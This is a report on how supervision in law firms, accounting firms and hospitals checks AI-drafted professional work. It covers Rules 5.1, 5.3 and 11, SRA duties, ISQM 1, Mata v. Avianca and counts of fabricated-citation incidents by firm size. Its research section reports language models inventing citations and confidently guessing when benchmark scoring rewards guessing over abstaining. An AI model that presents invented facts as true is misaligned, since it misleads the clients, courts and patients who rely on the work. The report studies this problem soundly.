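# Supervision by firms as a check on AI-produced work in law, accounting and medicine, and what happens without it

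## What supervision by a firm consists of, and who works without it

Practitioners in law, accounting and medicine are licensed individually, and whoever signs a court brief, an audit report or a prescription answers for it personally. Many practitioners also work in a law firm, an accounting firm, a hospital or a group practice, which has its own duties. Firm-level supervision means the duties and routines by which that business, as well as the person who signs, checks the work and answers for it. Regulators, fellow professionals and insurers add outside checks.

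Since late 2022, practitioners have been able to draft with language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The drafts usually read well, but some contain fabricated citations, which are references to a case, rule, quotation or source that does not exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI "hallucinations", the common word for falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Of those matters, 1,264 date from 2026. A lawyer who practises alone can file a draft with fabricated citations without a colleague seeing it, and a company can sell one through a website. Whether clients are worse off depends on whether a firm's review would have caught the errors or was mostly a formality.

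### Four layers of checking

The innermost layer of supervision is a second reader, who checks work before it leaves the firm. In a law firm, an associate (a junior lawyer) typically drafts the brief and a partner reads it. How closely the partner reads varies a great deal. In the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* (2025), the legal ethics specialist Lucian Pera recalled working for a lawyer who checked associates' work by going to the law library and pulling every case they cited. Pera does not necessarily do that himself now, but he accepts that he is responsible if he doesn't.

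A manager often checks the figures in a tax return against the client's documents. When a firm audits a listed company, a partner who took no part in the audit also reviews it. In a teaching hospital, a senior doctor reviews a trainee's diagnosis. Even when a doctor has no colleagues, a pharmacist, who usually works for a different business, checks the dose on a prescription before the patient gets the drug. But nobody else reads a lone lawyer's brief until it has been filed, when it goes to the opposing lawyer and the judge.

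Rules that hold firms and supervisors accountable are another layer, and they give the firm a reason to pay for the second reader. Supervisory liability falls on a manager who failed to make reasonable efforts to oversee someone else's work. For American lawyers, its main source is Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules. In the Massachusetts case *Smith v. Farwell* (2024), which the ABA Journal recounts, a lawyer explained that an associate and two recent law graduates had worked on memoranda that cited fictitious cases. The judge accepted that the lawyer was contrite but still ordered him to pay $2,000. Under vicarious liability, an accounting firm can owe damages for an employee's negligent tax return, and a hospital for an employed doctor's missed diagnosis, even if management did nothing wrong. Audit firms must also run a quality management system, a standing set of policies,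 reviews and monitoring that covers all their engagements.

The professions differ most in how they are inspected from outside. Regulators inspect the files of firms that audit listed companies, and many practices that audit smaller clients undergo peer review, in which outside accountants examine a sample of the work. A practice that only prepares tax returns generally undergoes neither. Accreditors inspect hospitals, and committees of doctors review diagnoses that turned out badly. American law has very little outside inspection. No inspector routinely checks the citations in a law firm's briefs, so the check comes in court, case by case, if an opponent or a judge looks them up.

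The last layer is the malpractice insurer, which pays negligence claims and so has a reason to ask how a practice reviews its work before quoting a premium. That reason is fairly direct for a wrong dose or a botched tax return, because the patient or taxpayer can often show a loss. It is weaker for a false citation in a brief. Nicole Hyland, a legal ethics and malpractice lawyer, told the ABA Journal that a client who sues must prove that the case would have been won if the firm had not been negligent. A lawyer who cites an invented precedent in a hopeless case may therefore face a fine and some humiliation without the insurer ever receiving a claim from the client.

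### Firms, solo practitioners and platforms

In this report, a firm has at least two professionals. A solo practitioner has no partner, employer or supervisor. A platform is a company that delivers professional work to the public mainly through software, whether or not it holds a licence as a firm.

| Layer | Firm | Solo practitioner | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Usual, to very different depths | None, unless the practitioner pays an outside colleague | Depends on the company; sometimes software alone |
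| Rules on firms and supervisors | Apply to managers and often to the firm itself | Personal duties, plus duties over any assistants | Apply in full only if the company holds a professional licence |
| Outside inspection | Regular for audits, common in hospitals, rare in law | As for firms if the practitioner performs audits; otherwise little | Mostly a matter of licence conditions |
| Malpractice insurer | Usual | Common, but not always compulsory | Varies; general business cover may take its place |

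Whether a platform must supervise its work depends almost entirely on entity regulation, in which a regulator licenses and disciplines the business that delivers the service as well as the individual professional. A regulator that licenses the company can require a named supervisor and insurance. Elsewhere, a company may present its product as software or general information, and the duties of a law or accounting firm may then not apply to it.

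The distinction between a firm and a solo practitioner is also not always clear. Two partners who each handle their own clients and never read each other's work are legally a firm but work as solo practitioners. A doctor in solo practice who treats patients at a hospital is overseen by that hospital's committees for at least part of the work.

Medicine has the best figures on who works alone, which come from a recurring survey by the American Medical Association (AMA). The 2024 survey covered 5,000 US physicians who had finished their training and cared for patients at least 20 hours a week. According to Becker's ASC's *How physician practice types have changed since 2012*, 11.9% of physicians were in solo practice in 2024, down from 18.4% in 2012. *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025) reports that 47.4% worked in practices of ten or fewer doctors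 in 2024, down from 61.4% in 2012 and about 80% in the 1980s. Another 
34.5% figure covers physicians in hospital-owned practices, and 12.2% worked directly for a hospital as employees or contractors. American medicine has long been moving towards larger organisations, which tend to have more of the four layers.

Current figures for the share of lawyers or accountants who work alone are hard to find. The ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025) gives a total of 1.37 million active lawyers in the United States in 2025, but that total does not show how many practise alone. Without knowing the share who do, it is hard to tell whether sole practitioners are overrepresented among the lawyers whom courts catch with false citations. Suppose half of the lawyers caught practise alone. That would be alarming if a tenth of the lawyers who file briefs did, but unremarkable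 if half did.

### How a language model comes to invent a citation

A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this stage alone creates falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof uses a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, which are sorted into true and false by the probability the model assigns to each. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, subject to two corrections that are small when possible false answers far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The sorting goes well for spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none. In a simplified setting, the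 model invents such facts at a rate that is at least roughly the fraction of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

A legal citation combines a recurring pattern with a one-off fact. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of US appeals courts. This format recurs so often that a model learns it almost perfectly, but which case begins on that page is a one-off fact. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, complete with court and year. The page is real, but the case on it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The same problem occurs with academic references. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language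 Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different, believable but incorrect title.

Developers train the model further to remove such errors, and it often does decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it declined to answer more often.

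*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, also offers some evidence about what happens inside a model when it invents a fact. It describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default makes the model reply that it lacks the information. A signal for familiar names switches that default off. The signal can fire even when the model recognises a name but holds no facts about it, and the model then invents a plausible answer. The researchers could produce this effect by forcing the signal on, which led the model to state that an unknown man named Michael Batkin plays chess. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and they did not test case names, but a half-familiar case name seems like the sort of prompt that would cause the same error.

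How often a model gives false citations depends heavily on which model it is and whether it can search. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. Around 25% of the case citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. In medicine, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented a paper in 35.3% of their answers. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, found that telling models to admit uncertainty reduced confident inventions but did not make the citations more accurate. The lack of search matters a lot in these last two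 tests, and a lawyer with a good research tool should do better. Such tools are still not safe, since an evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?* found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

False references are hard for a second reader to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the list of authors was correct only about half the time, usually because invented co-authors followed a real first author. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites audits in which several expert reviewers failed to flag false references in conference papers. A partner who reads a brief for argument and style will not learn whether its cases exist, so somebody has to look them up.

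Software can do part of the looking up for a practitioner without colleagues. Liu and colleagues built a checking system on GPT-5 with access to legal databases, and it caught 84.4% of the errors they planted in excerpts from briefs. It reliably caught cases that did not exist, but it caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, and its score on a measure that also counts false alarms was only 55.0%, so a person would still have to check what it flagged.

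### Mata v. Avianca

The first famous case of this kind came from a firm. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman in New York, had to respond on a question of federal law he did not know, and his research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT for cases and got ones that did not exist. Because Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar but had not opened a single case, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the decisions, but the two men stood by them for weeks. When the court demanded copies, they supplied excerpts, including one from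 an invented appeals court ruling, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which carried real judges' names and legal analysis that Judge Castel called "gibberish". In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and the firm jointly, under a federal rule that ordinarily holds a law firm responsible for its lawyers' violations. He also attached the fake ruling to his opinion as a warning, and according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly included its text with live links.

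LoDuca also read the brief, and the firm was answerable for it, yet the opposing side discovered the problem. This one case doesn't show that review inside firms is a formality, partly because his reading was so cursory and partly because of how such cases come to light. The UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those in which somebody got caught and a court reported it. Successful reviews are even less likely to become known, because a partner who looks up a citation, finds nothing and removes it before filing leaves no public record.

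## What the professional rules require of firms, solo practitioners and platforms

Judge Castel could penalise Levidow, Levidow & Oberman along with its two lawyers because a federal court rule allows sanctions against law firms. Few other American rules for lawyers apply to firms. State codes of conduct mostly bind individuals, so the duty to supervise work inside an American law firm usually falls on particular lawyers rather than on the firm. In England the regulator licenses firms as well as individual lawyers. Accounting rules go further for some audits and require a reviewer who took no part in the work, even if the auditor has to find one outside the firm. The amount of protection a client loses by going to a solo practitioner or a platform therefore depends on the profession and the country.

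### American lawyers

Nearly every state has adopted some version of the ABA's Model Rules, in which Rule 5.1 deals with lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers. Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer*, has the same three paragraphs as the model:

- Under paragraph (a), partners and other managers must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that all its lawyers follow the rules.
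- Under paragraph (b), a lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer's conduct conforms.
- Under paragraph (c), a lawyer answers for someone else's violation after ordering it or knowingly approving it. A partner or direct supervisor also answers for it after learning of it in time to limit the harm and doing nothing.

Suppose an associate files a brief with an invented case, and the partner in charge never opened it. Paragraph (c) of Rule 5.1 does not apply, because the partner did not know about the invented case. Paragraph (b) might, because under the official comments a junior's misconduct can reveal poor supervision even if the supervisor knew nothing about it. The firm's managers might also have breached paragraph (a) if they had no policy on AI drafts. But a firm can satisfy all of Rule 5.1 and still send out a false citation,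 and a lawyer faces no discipline for what a colleague did except under these paragraphs or a general ban on helping others break the rules.

The rule does not require a second person to read every brief. Under the comments, managers should have policies on conflicts of interest, deadlines, client money and the supervision of inexperienced lawyers. In a small firm of experienced lawyers, "informal supervision and periodic review" will ordinarily be enough. Two partners with 20 years of practice each can therefore comply without reading much of each other's work, and a client who leaves them for a solo practitioner loses less supervision than the rule's title suggests.

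States also differ. As of October 2024, Ohio's *Rule 5.1* contained only paragraph (c), with (a) and (b) left blank. New York and New Jersey, by contrast, place a duty on the law firm itself. Comparing false citations in Ohio and its neighbours would roughly test whether paragraphs (a) and (b) have any effect, although federal courts in all those states apply the same federal rule on sanctions.

A lawyer with no colleagues has no other lawyer to supervise, so Rule 5.1 gives clients no check on that lawyer's own work. Rule 5.3 repeats the three paragraphs for helpers who are not lawyers, so it still protects clients when a solo practitioner has staff. *Good Help* (Fucile, 2024) recounts two cases from Washington State. In one, the state's highest court disbarred a solo practitioner who learned that her office manager was overbilling clients and did not stop it. In the other, a solo practitioner's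 assistant used the firm's trust account for a cheque fraud. The lawyer had no part in the fraud, but the court disciplined him because he had left the bookkeeping entirely to the assistant.

Lawyers disagree about whether Rule 5.3 also covers AI, partly because of one word in its title. In 2012 the ABA changed nonlawyer "assistants" to "assistance", which some lawyers read as broad enough to include software. According to Fucile, the ABA made the change to clarify that the rule covers outside contractors as well as employees, and both versions are plainly about human beings. The comments to the rule, however, give the broader reading some support. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) lists an internet service that stores client information among its examples of outside help, and Florida's version of the list includes generative AI. A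 lawyer who uses such a service must make reasonable efforts to ensure that it works in a way compatible with the lawyer's own duties.

Arkansas went further and rewrote the rule itself. In June 2025 the state's supreme court proposed changing the title to "assistance" but left "person" in the text. The court's final version, *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), replaces "person" with "nonlawyer assistance" and adds a comment that the term includes generative AI platforms. A solo practitioner in Arkansas or Florida therefore has something to supervise after all. Paragraph (c) of the Arkansas rule fits AI poorly, because a lawyer who files an invented case rarely knows about it in time to act. A new passage in the preamble closes that gap by providing that the use of AI does not excuse or mitigate any violation.

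The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have managers make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI, and would have lawyers instruct and supervise human assistants in their use of it. The proposal treats AI as a tool, not as an assistant. A separate comment would require lawyers to verify that every authority they cite to a court exists and is described accurately. This requirement would apply in full to solo practitioners. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026.

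The ABA reached much the same position without amending its rules. Formal Opinion 512, issued by its ethics committee in July 2024, interprets the existing rules as requiring managers to set clear policies on generative AI and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff comply, including through training. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but a lawyer must review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. The opinion is advisory, though state authorities often follow the ABA's reading. A solo practitioner can check AI output as the opinion requires, but would be the only person covered by any policy they set.

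Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Castel applied, works differently from all of these. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. If that is untrue, the judge may sanction any responsible lawyer, law firm or party. Under the text of the rule that the law firm Benesch published alongside a proposed amendment, "absent exceptional circumstances, a law firm must be held jointly responsible". The rule does not list reasonable efforts at supervision as a defence. The amendment, from a bill in Congress, would require judges to impose a sanction, which is now discretionary.

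Firms did not always share the penalty. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that an earlier wording of Rule 11 allowed judges to sanction only the signer, not the signer's firm. In a 1993 appeal, Judge Stahl moved a sanction from a law firm to its lawyers. The rule's present sentence on joint responsibility dates from a revision that took effect in December 1993. It gives partners a financial reason to care about a colleague's filing, but it gives no one else such a reason when a lawyer practices alone.

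None of this applies to a typical platform. Non-lawyers generally cannot own American law firms, so a company with outside investors usually sells its product as software or information. Florida's comments on Rule 5.3 also bar a lawyer from taking a job with non-lawyers to supply the supervision that the rule requires. If a customer without a lawyer files a platform's draft, the customer signs it, and Rule 11 has no category for the company that wrote it. State laws against unauthorised legal practice may stop the company from operating, but they do not require it to check its work. A customer harmed by the draft may be able to sue for negligence afterwards. Fucile notes that in Washington a non-lawyer business that gives legal advice owes the same standard of care as a lawyer, and cites a 2002 case against an insurer and its claims adjuster.

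### England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses both solicitors and their firms, so the duties extend from the person who drafts the work to the firm that bills for it. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, sets out those duties. It followed 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to the New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. The notice mostly explains existing rules, but a solicitor who disregards it risks disciplinary action.

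Under paragraph 3.5 of the Code of Conduct for Solicitors, anyone who supervises others must do so effectively and remains accountable for those people's work. The paragraph does not include the "reasonable efforts" language of the American rule. The separate Code of Conduct for Firms requires firms to have effective governance, systems and controls (paragraph 2.1) and an effective system for supervising clients' matters (paragraph 4.4). Managers share responsibility for the firm's compliance, and each can be held responsible for all of it. A compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision.

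Firms must also have at least one person who has practised as a lawyer for three years or more to supervise their regulated work. The supervisor can be a manager, an employee or someone from outside the firm. A newly qualified solicitor opening a practice alone would have to bring in someone more experienced, but a solicitor with three years' practice can be the supervisor and also do all the work.

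Audley (2021), in *Sole Practitioners and Supervision Duties*, explains that the SRA authorises a traditional sole practitioner in England as a recognised sole practice, so the Code for Firms applies, but one person may be the author, supervisor, manager and compliance officer. Since November 2019 solicitors have also been able to work freelance without getting a firm authorised by the SRA, in which case the Code for Firms does not apply. The compliance company VinciWorks points out in *New SRA guidance on effective supervision* that neither group has a regulatory duty to be supervised.

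Under the notice, a solicitor who uses AI remains accountable for its output because AI has no separate legal personality. A supervisor may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. What counts as adequate review of human staff's work was already in dispute, in litigation that began with a claim for unpaid legal fees.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys instructed another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. A Goldsmith Bowers employee without a practising certificate ran the claim. On 16 September 2025 the High Court held that a person without authorisation could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes how the ruling raised the possibility that ordinary delegation inside law firms was a criminal offence. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives,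 many of whose members do such work without being solicitors, appealed.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in March 2026. Under the judgment, as quoted in *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026), an unauthorised person may perform any litigation task for an authorised individual who retains responsibility for it. The law then treats the authorised individual as the one conducting the litigation. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of barristers, the unauthorised person does not need express instructions in each case, and the regulators must decide what supervision is necessary. Lady Justice Andrews cautioned, however, that an offence still occurs if the unauthorised person is really running the case (LexisNexis, 2026).

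The SRA rewrote its supervision guidance in June 2026. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that solicitors can delegate through standard processes as well as by assigning individual tasks, provided that unusual issues go to a supervisor. For example, it is acceptable for a solicitor in a personal injury practice to oversee paralegals through structured workflows, regular meetings and quality checks, but unacceptable for a solicitor with a full caseload to supervise ten paralegals and look at their work every few months. The SRA's *Effective supervision guidance* says a supervisor should know something about each matter, monitor "a meaningful sample" of the work, or do both, depending on the risks.

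English firms, like American ones, can therefore comply without having a second person read every document. The difference is that the SRA expects English firms to show that their sampling works. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) advises firms with many unqualified staff for each solicitor, especially those in personal injury, debt collection and high-volume consumer claims, to review how they operate. The same advice seems to suit a firm that has replaced those staff with AI, since the guidance lets AI support supervision only if an authorised individual remains accountable for the process and the work.

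A platform with no authorised individual cannot lawfully conduct a client's litigation. But English law reserves only a few kinds of legal work to authorised people, and these do not include general advice or will-writing. A company that sells those services through software does not have to follow the SRA's codes unless it seeks authorisation.

### Accountants

Audit standards regulate quality mainly at the level of the firm. International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1), which took effect in December 2022, requires a firm to identify what could damage the quality of its engagements, design a response to each risk, and monitor whether the responses work. A senior leader, usually the managing partner, takes ultimate responsibility for the system and evaluates it at least once a year. If a firm's auditors used a language model to summarise leases, the firm would have to consider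 the risk that the summaries are wrong and decide who checks them against the leases.

ISQM 1 covers sole practitioners who perform audits and, unlike the American rules for lawyers, addresses the problem of who checks their work. People who worked on an engagement may not inspect it afterwards as part of the firm's monitoring, so an auditor without colleagues has to bring in an outsider for that inspection. Much of the rest is still self-supervision, since the same person identifies the risks, writes the responses and evaluates the result.

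The United States has two counterparts to ISQM 1. For audits of private companies, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has a standard modelled on it, and firms had until 15 December 2025 to put their systems in place. For audits of listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted its own standard, QC 1000, in May 2024. QC 1000 would require firms to report their annual evaluation to the board, and the largest firms would need to have an outsider assess part of their quality control. In August 2025 the board postponed the effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026, so its older, less detailed standards still applied at the start of that month.

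The engagement quality review is the closest thing to a compulsory second reader in any of the three professions. Before an audit firm can release its report on an American listed company, a reviewer from outside the audit team must examine the team's significant judgements and approve the release. The reviewer must be a partner, someone of equivalent standing or a qualified person from outside the firm. A sole practitioner who audits a listed company has to hire an outside reviewer. The reviewer concentrates on the difficult judgements and does not repeat the audit, so an AI error in a routine document could still go undetected.

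Peer review also applies to sole practitioners. Firms in the AICPA's programme that audit private companies undergo peer review every three years, and most states require it for a firm's licence. The reviewer often sees an engagement long after clients and banks have relied on it, so the review may improve next year's work but does not protect a client whose accounts already contain an error.

Tax work has much weaker rules. Section 10.36 of Circular 230, the US Treasury's regulations for people who represent taxpayers, requires whoever has principal authority over a firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures for everyone in it. That person can generally be disciplined only if there is a pattern of violations and they were reckless, wilful or grossly incompetent, or should have known of the pattern and did not act promptly. One return with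 an invented deduction would not normally be enough. A tax adviser who works alone has no staff for these procedures to cover.

Many tax preparers are not covered by Circular 230. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS had no power to license people who only prepare returns. An unlicensed preparer or an online tax service can therefore operate without anyone who owes the duty in section 10.36. Paid preparers, licensed or not, can still face separate tax penalties, but those apply after the error has been made.

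### Doctors

Hospitals are vicariously liable for the doctors they employ, and in many states they also owe patients a duty of their own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital must select and retain competent doctors and oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls. This duty can cover even a self-employed doctor who uses the hospital.

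Hospitals carry out that duty mainly through credentialing. A committee checks a doctor's training, licence and record before the hospital lets the doctor treat patients, and periodically after that. Federal law also requires hospitals to consult a national database of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards. These checks assess the doctor in general and would not catch a wrong dose in an AI-drafted discharge note. A nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor would have to notice the error.

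Rules on physician assistants and nurse practitioners come closer to requiring that someone check the work. Both professions diagnose and prescribe without a medical degree, and many states require them to have a written agreement with a doctor who supervises or collaborates with them. Missouri's law is unusually specific and requires the doctor to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks. No American rule for law firms sets a minimum share of work to review. But more than half the states let experienced nurse practitioners work without an agreement. No state requires one for fully trained doctors, so nobody has to review the charts of a doctor in solo practice.

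Platforms face a different kind of rule, the restriction many states place on the corporate practice of medicine. In these states, a company owned by people who are not doctors may not practise medicine, and some states also bar it from employing doctors to do so. The rule is meant to keep investors from steering treatment. Online health companies usually respond by splitting the business between a corporation owned by a doctor, which treats the patients, and the platform, which sells that corporation software, marketing and administration. Oregon tightened its limits on such arrangements in 2025.

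The split between the doctor's corporation and the platform leaves a licensed doctor answerable for each prescription, but those responsible for the care may not control how it is provided. The corporation owes the duties of an employer, while the platform may choose the AI system, design the screen on which the doctor approves its advice, and influence how many patients the doctor sees in an hour. If a product gives advice without a clinician, the rules on supervising clinicians do not apply.

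### Which duties survive

In the table below, "intact" means that one person or body must still check another's work or answer for it, and "empty" means that the supervisor and the supervised are the same person. The last column assumes that the platform has no professional licence, because a licence can impose all of the duties.

| Duty | Firm | Solo practitioner | Unlicensed platform |
|---|---|---|---|
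| US law: firm-wide measures and direct supervision, Rule 5.1(a) and (b) | Intact in most states | Empty | Does not reach |
| US law: oversight of non-lawyers, Rule 5.3 | Intact | Intact over staff, and over AI in some states, including Arkansas and Florida; otherwise empty | Does not reach |
| US law: joint responsibility for filings, Rule 11(c)(1) | Intact | Empty | Does not reach |
| England: supervision system and compliance officer | Intact | Intact over staff; empty for the practitioner's own work | Does not reach |
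| England: supervisor with three years' practice | Intact | Empty, though it still sets a minimum of experience | Does not reach |
| Audit: quality management system | Intact | Largely empty, but ISQM 1 requires an outsider for inspections | Does not reach |
| Audit: engagement quality review | Intact for listed companies | Intact, through an outside reviewer | Does not reach |
| Audit: peer review | Intact | Intact | Does not reach |
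| US tax: firm procedures, Circular 230 section 10.36 | Intact if a licensed adviser is in charge | Empty | Does not reach |
| Medicine: employer's liability | Intact | Intact over staff; empty for the doctor's own work | Does not reach if a separate corporation employs the doctors |
| Medicine: hospital credentialing | Intact in hospitals | Intact for hospital work only | Does not reach |
| Medicine: oversight of physician assistants and nurse practitioners | Intact where state law requires it | Intact over staff; empty for the doctor's own work | Does not reach |
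| All three: the individual's duty of competence | Intact | Intact | Does not reach |

Supervision duties have the least practical effect on solo lawyers and tax advisers. Solo auditors remain subject to more outside checks because their rules were written for the benefit of investors and lenders, who rely on the accounts but did not choose the auditor.

### Whether the duty of competence makes up the loss

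There is a reasonable argument that clients of solo practitioners lose nothing when supervision rules don't apply. A solo practitioner who files an invented case breaches the same duties of competence and candour as an associate in a large firm, and can lose the same licence. Under the comments on Rule 5.1, supervision leaves each lawyer's personal duty unchanged, and the SRA's notice makes the same point about AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position on doctors in 2024. The rules also rarely entitle a client to have a second person check the work, so a solo practitioner's client may seem to lose only some paperwork.

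Supervision could do harm if it encourages people to rely on each other instead of checking the work. LoDuca signed without reading any of the cited cases because he trusted Schwartz. A lawyer who knows that nobody else will check the brief before it is filed has a strong reason to look up the citations, and would also have to pay all of any fine.

This argument shows that the required standard of work is the same, but not that the resulting work is equally good. A duty to be competent gives a lawyer a reason to check, but it does little to catch a mistake the lawyer has already looked at and believed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer misses one false citation in ten and a colleague who looks up every case misses one in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one in 50 gets past both. If the colleague reads only for grammar and trusts the author on the citations, one in ten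 still gets through. The value of a second reader therefore depends on separate checking, which most of the rules encourage but few require.

The duties also differ in when they apply. Even before any client suffers, a regulator can in principle discipline managers who have no system for checking AI work. An American solo practitioner with no staff owes no comparable duty to have a system, so the regulator usually has to wait for a bad filing. This difference matters more where regulators look at firms' systems in advance, which regulators of American lawyers seldom do.

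Audit regulators require a sole practitioner who audits a listed company to have an outside reviewer, however competent the practitioner is. The rule shows that a profession can keep a second reader without making everyone join a firm. It is also evidence that the people who wrote the standards thought individual competence was not enough, though it does not prove that the reviewer catches much.

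If no licensed person takes responsibility for a platform's work, no individual duty of competence applies, and the customer can rely only on negligence and consumer law. Hiring one professional would formally fill this gap, because that person would answer for everything the platform produced. But the SRA does not accept it as adequate supervision when a busy solicitor looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months, and an AI system can produce far more drafts than ten paralegals.

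## Counts of court decisions by size of firm

If review inside firms stops false citations, lawyers who practise alone should file more of them than lawyers with colleagues. The best evidence is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, which counts American court cases by size of law firm. Half of the firms were solo practices. Solo practitioners make up only about a quarter to a little over a third of American lawyers in private practice, so they are overrepresented. Lawyers in firms of more than 100 appear far less often. Supervision may explain part of that gap, but so may differences in how often these lawyers go to court and who reads their filings.

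### The database behind the count

Pfefferkorn took her cases from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. The 2,203 court matters in *Commit or Abstain?* come from the same database. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, with some exceptions.

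The database held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By May 2026 the total was 1,455, and by 23 November it was 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases may now be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, which was then only a little more than half over. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the slowdown, but it is too early to be sure of one, partly because courts may have become less inclined to write about each incident.

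Charlotin himself thinks the total is small, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented incidents with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one incident per 42,000 cases. The true rate among legal briefs must be higher, since many of those cases never involved a brief and many false citations escape notice.

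Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the entries on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 from the United States, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The split between the two groups has hardly changed during this growth. Pfefferkorn's download a year earlier contained 160 cases of people representing themselves and 117 that the database listed under lawyers and their staff.

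The database has no category for platforms. When a customer buys a draft from a website and files it without a lawyer, the database lists the customer as self-represented. Courts often do not find out which product the person used. Some of the 885 entries may be platform failures, but nobody can tell how many, and counts of this kind cannot show whether platforms do better or worse than solo practitioners.

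### How Pfefferkorn sorted the firms

Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025. They covered court orders from June 2023, the month of *Mata v. Avianca*, to 7 October 2025. She kept the 117 entries that named a lawyer, a paralegal or a federal defender, then removed one duplicate and two cases in which the litigants had in fact represented themselves, leaving 114.

For each case, she read the court's order to find out who had filed the suspect material and where that lawyer worked. If the order did not say, she checked the court docket. She took the number of lawyers at each firm from its website or from legal directories. Some cases involved two firms, for example when a local firm filed a brief that another firm had drafted. She counted both unless the court had faulted only one, so the 114 cases produced 129 entries.

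| Lawyers in the firm | Incidents | Share of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (solo) | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–200 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 201–500 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 501–700 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 701–1,000 | 0 | 0% |
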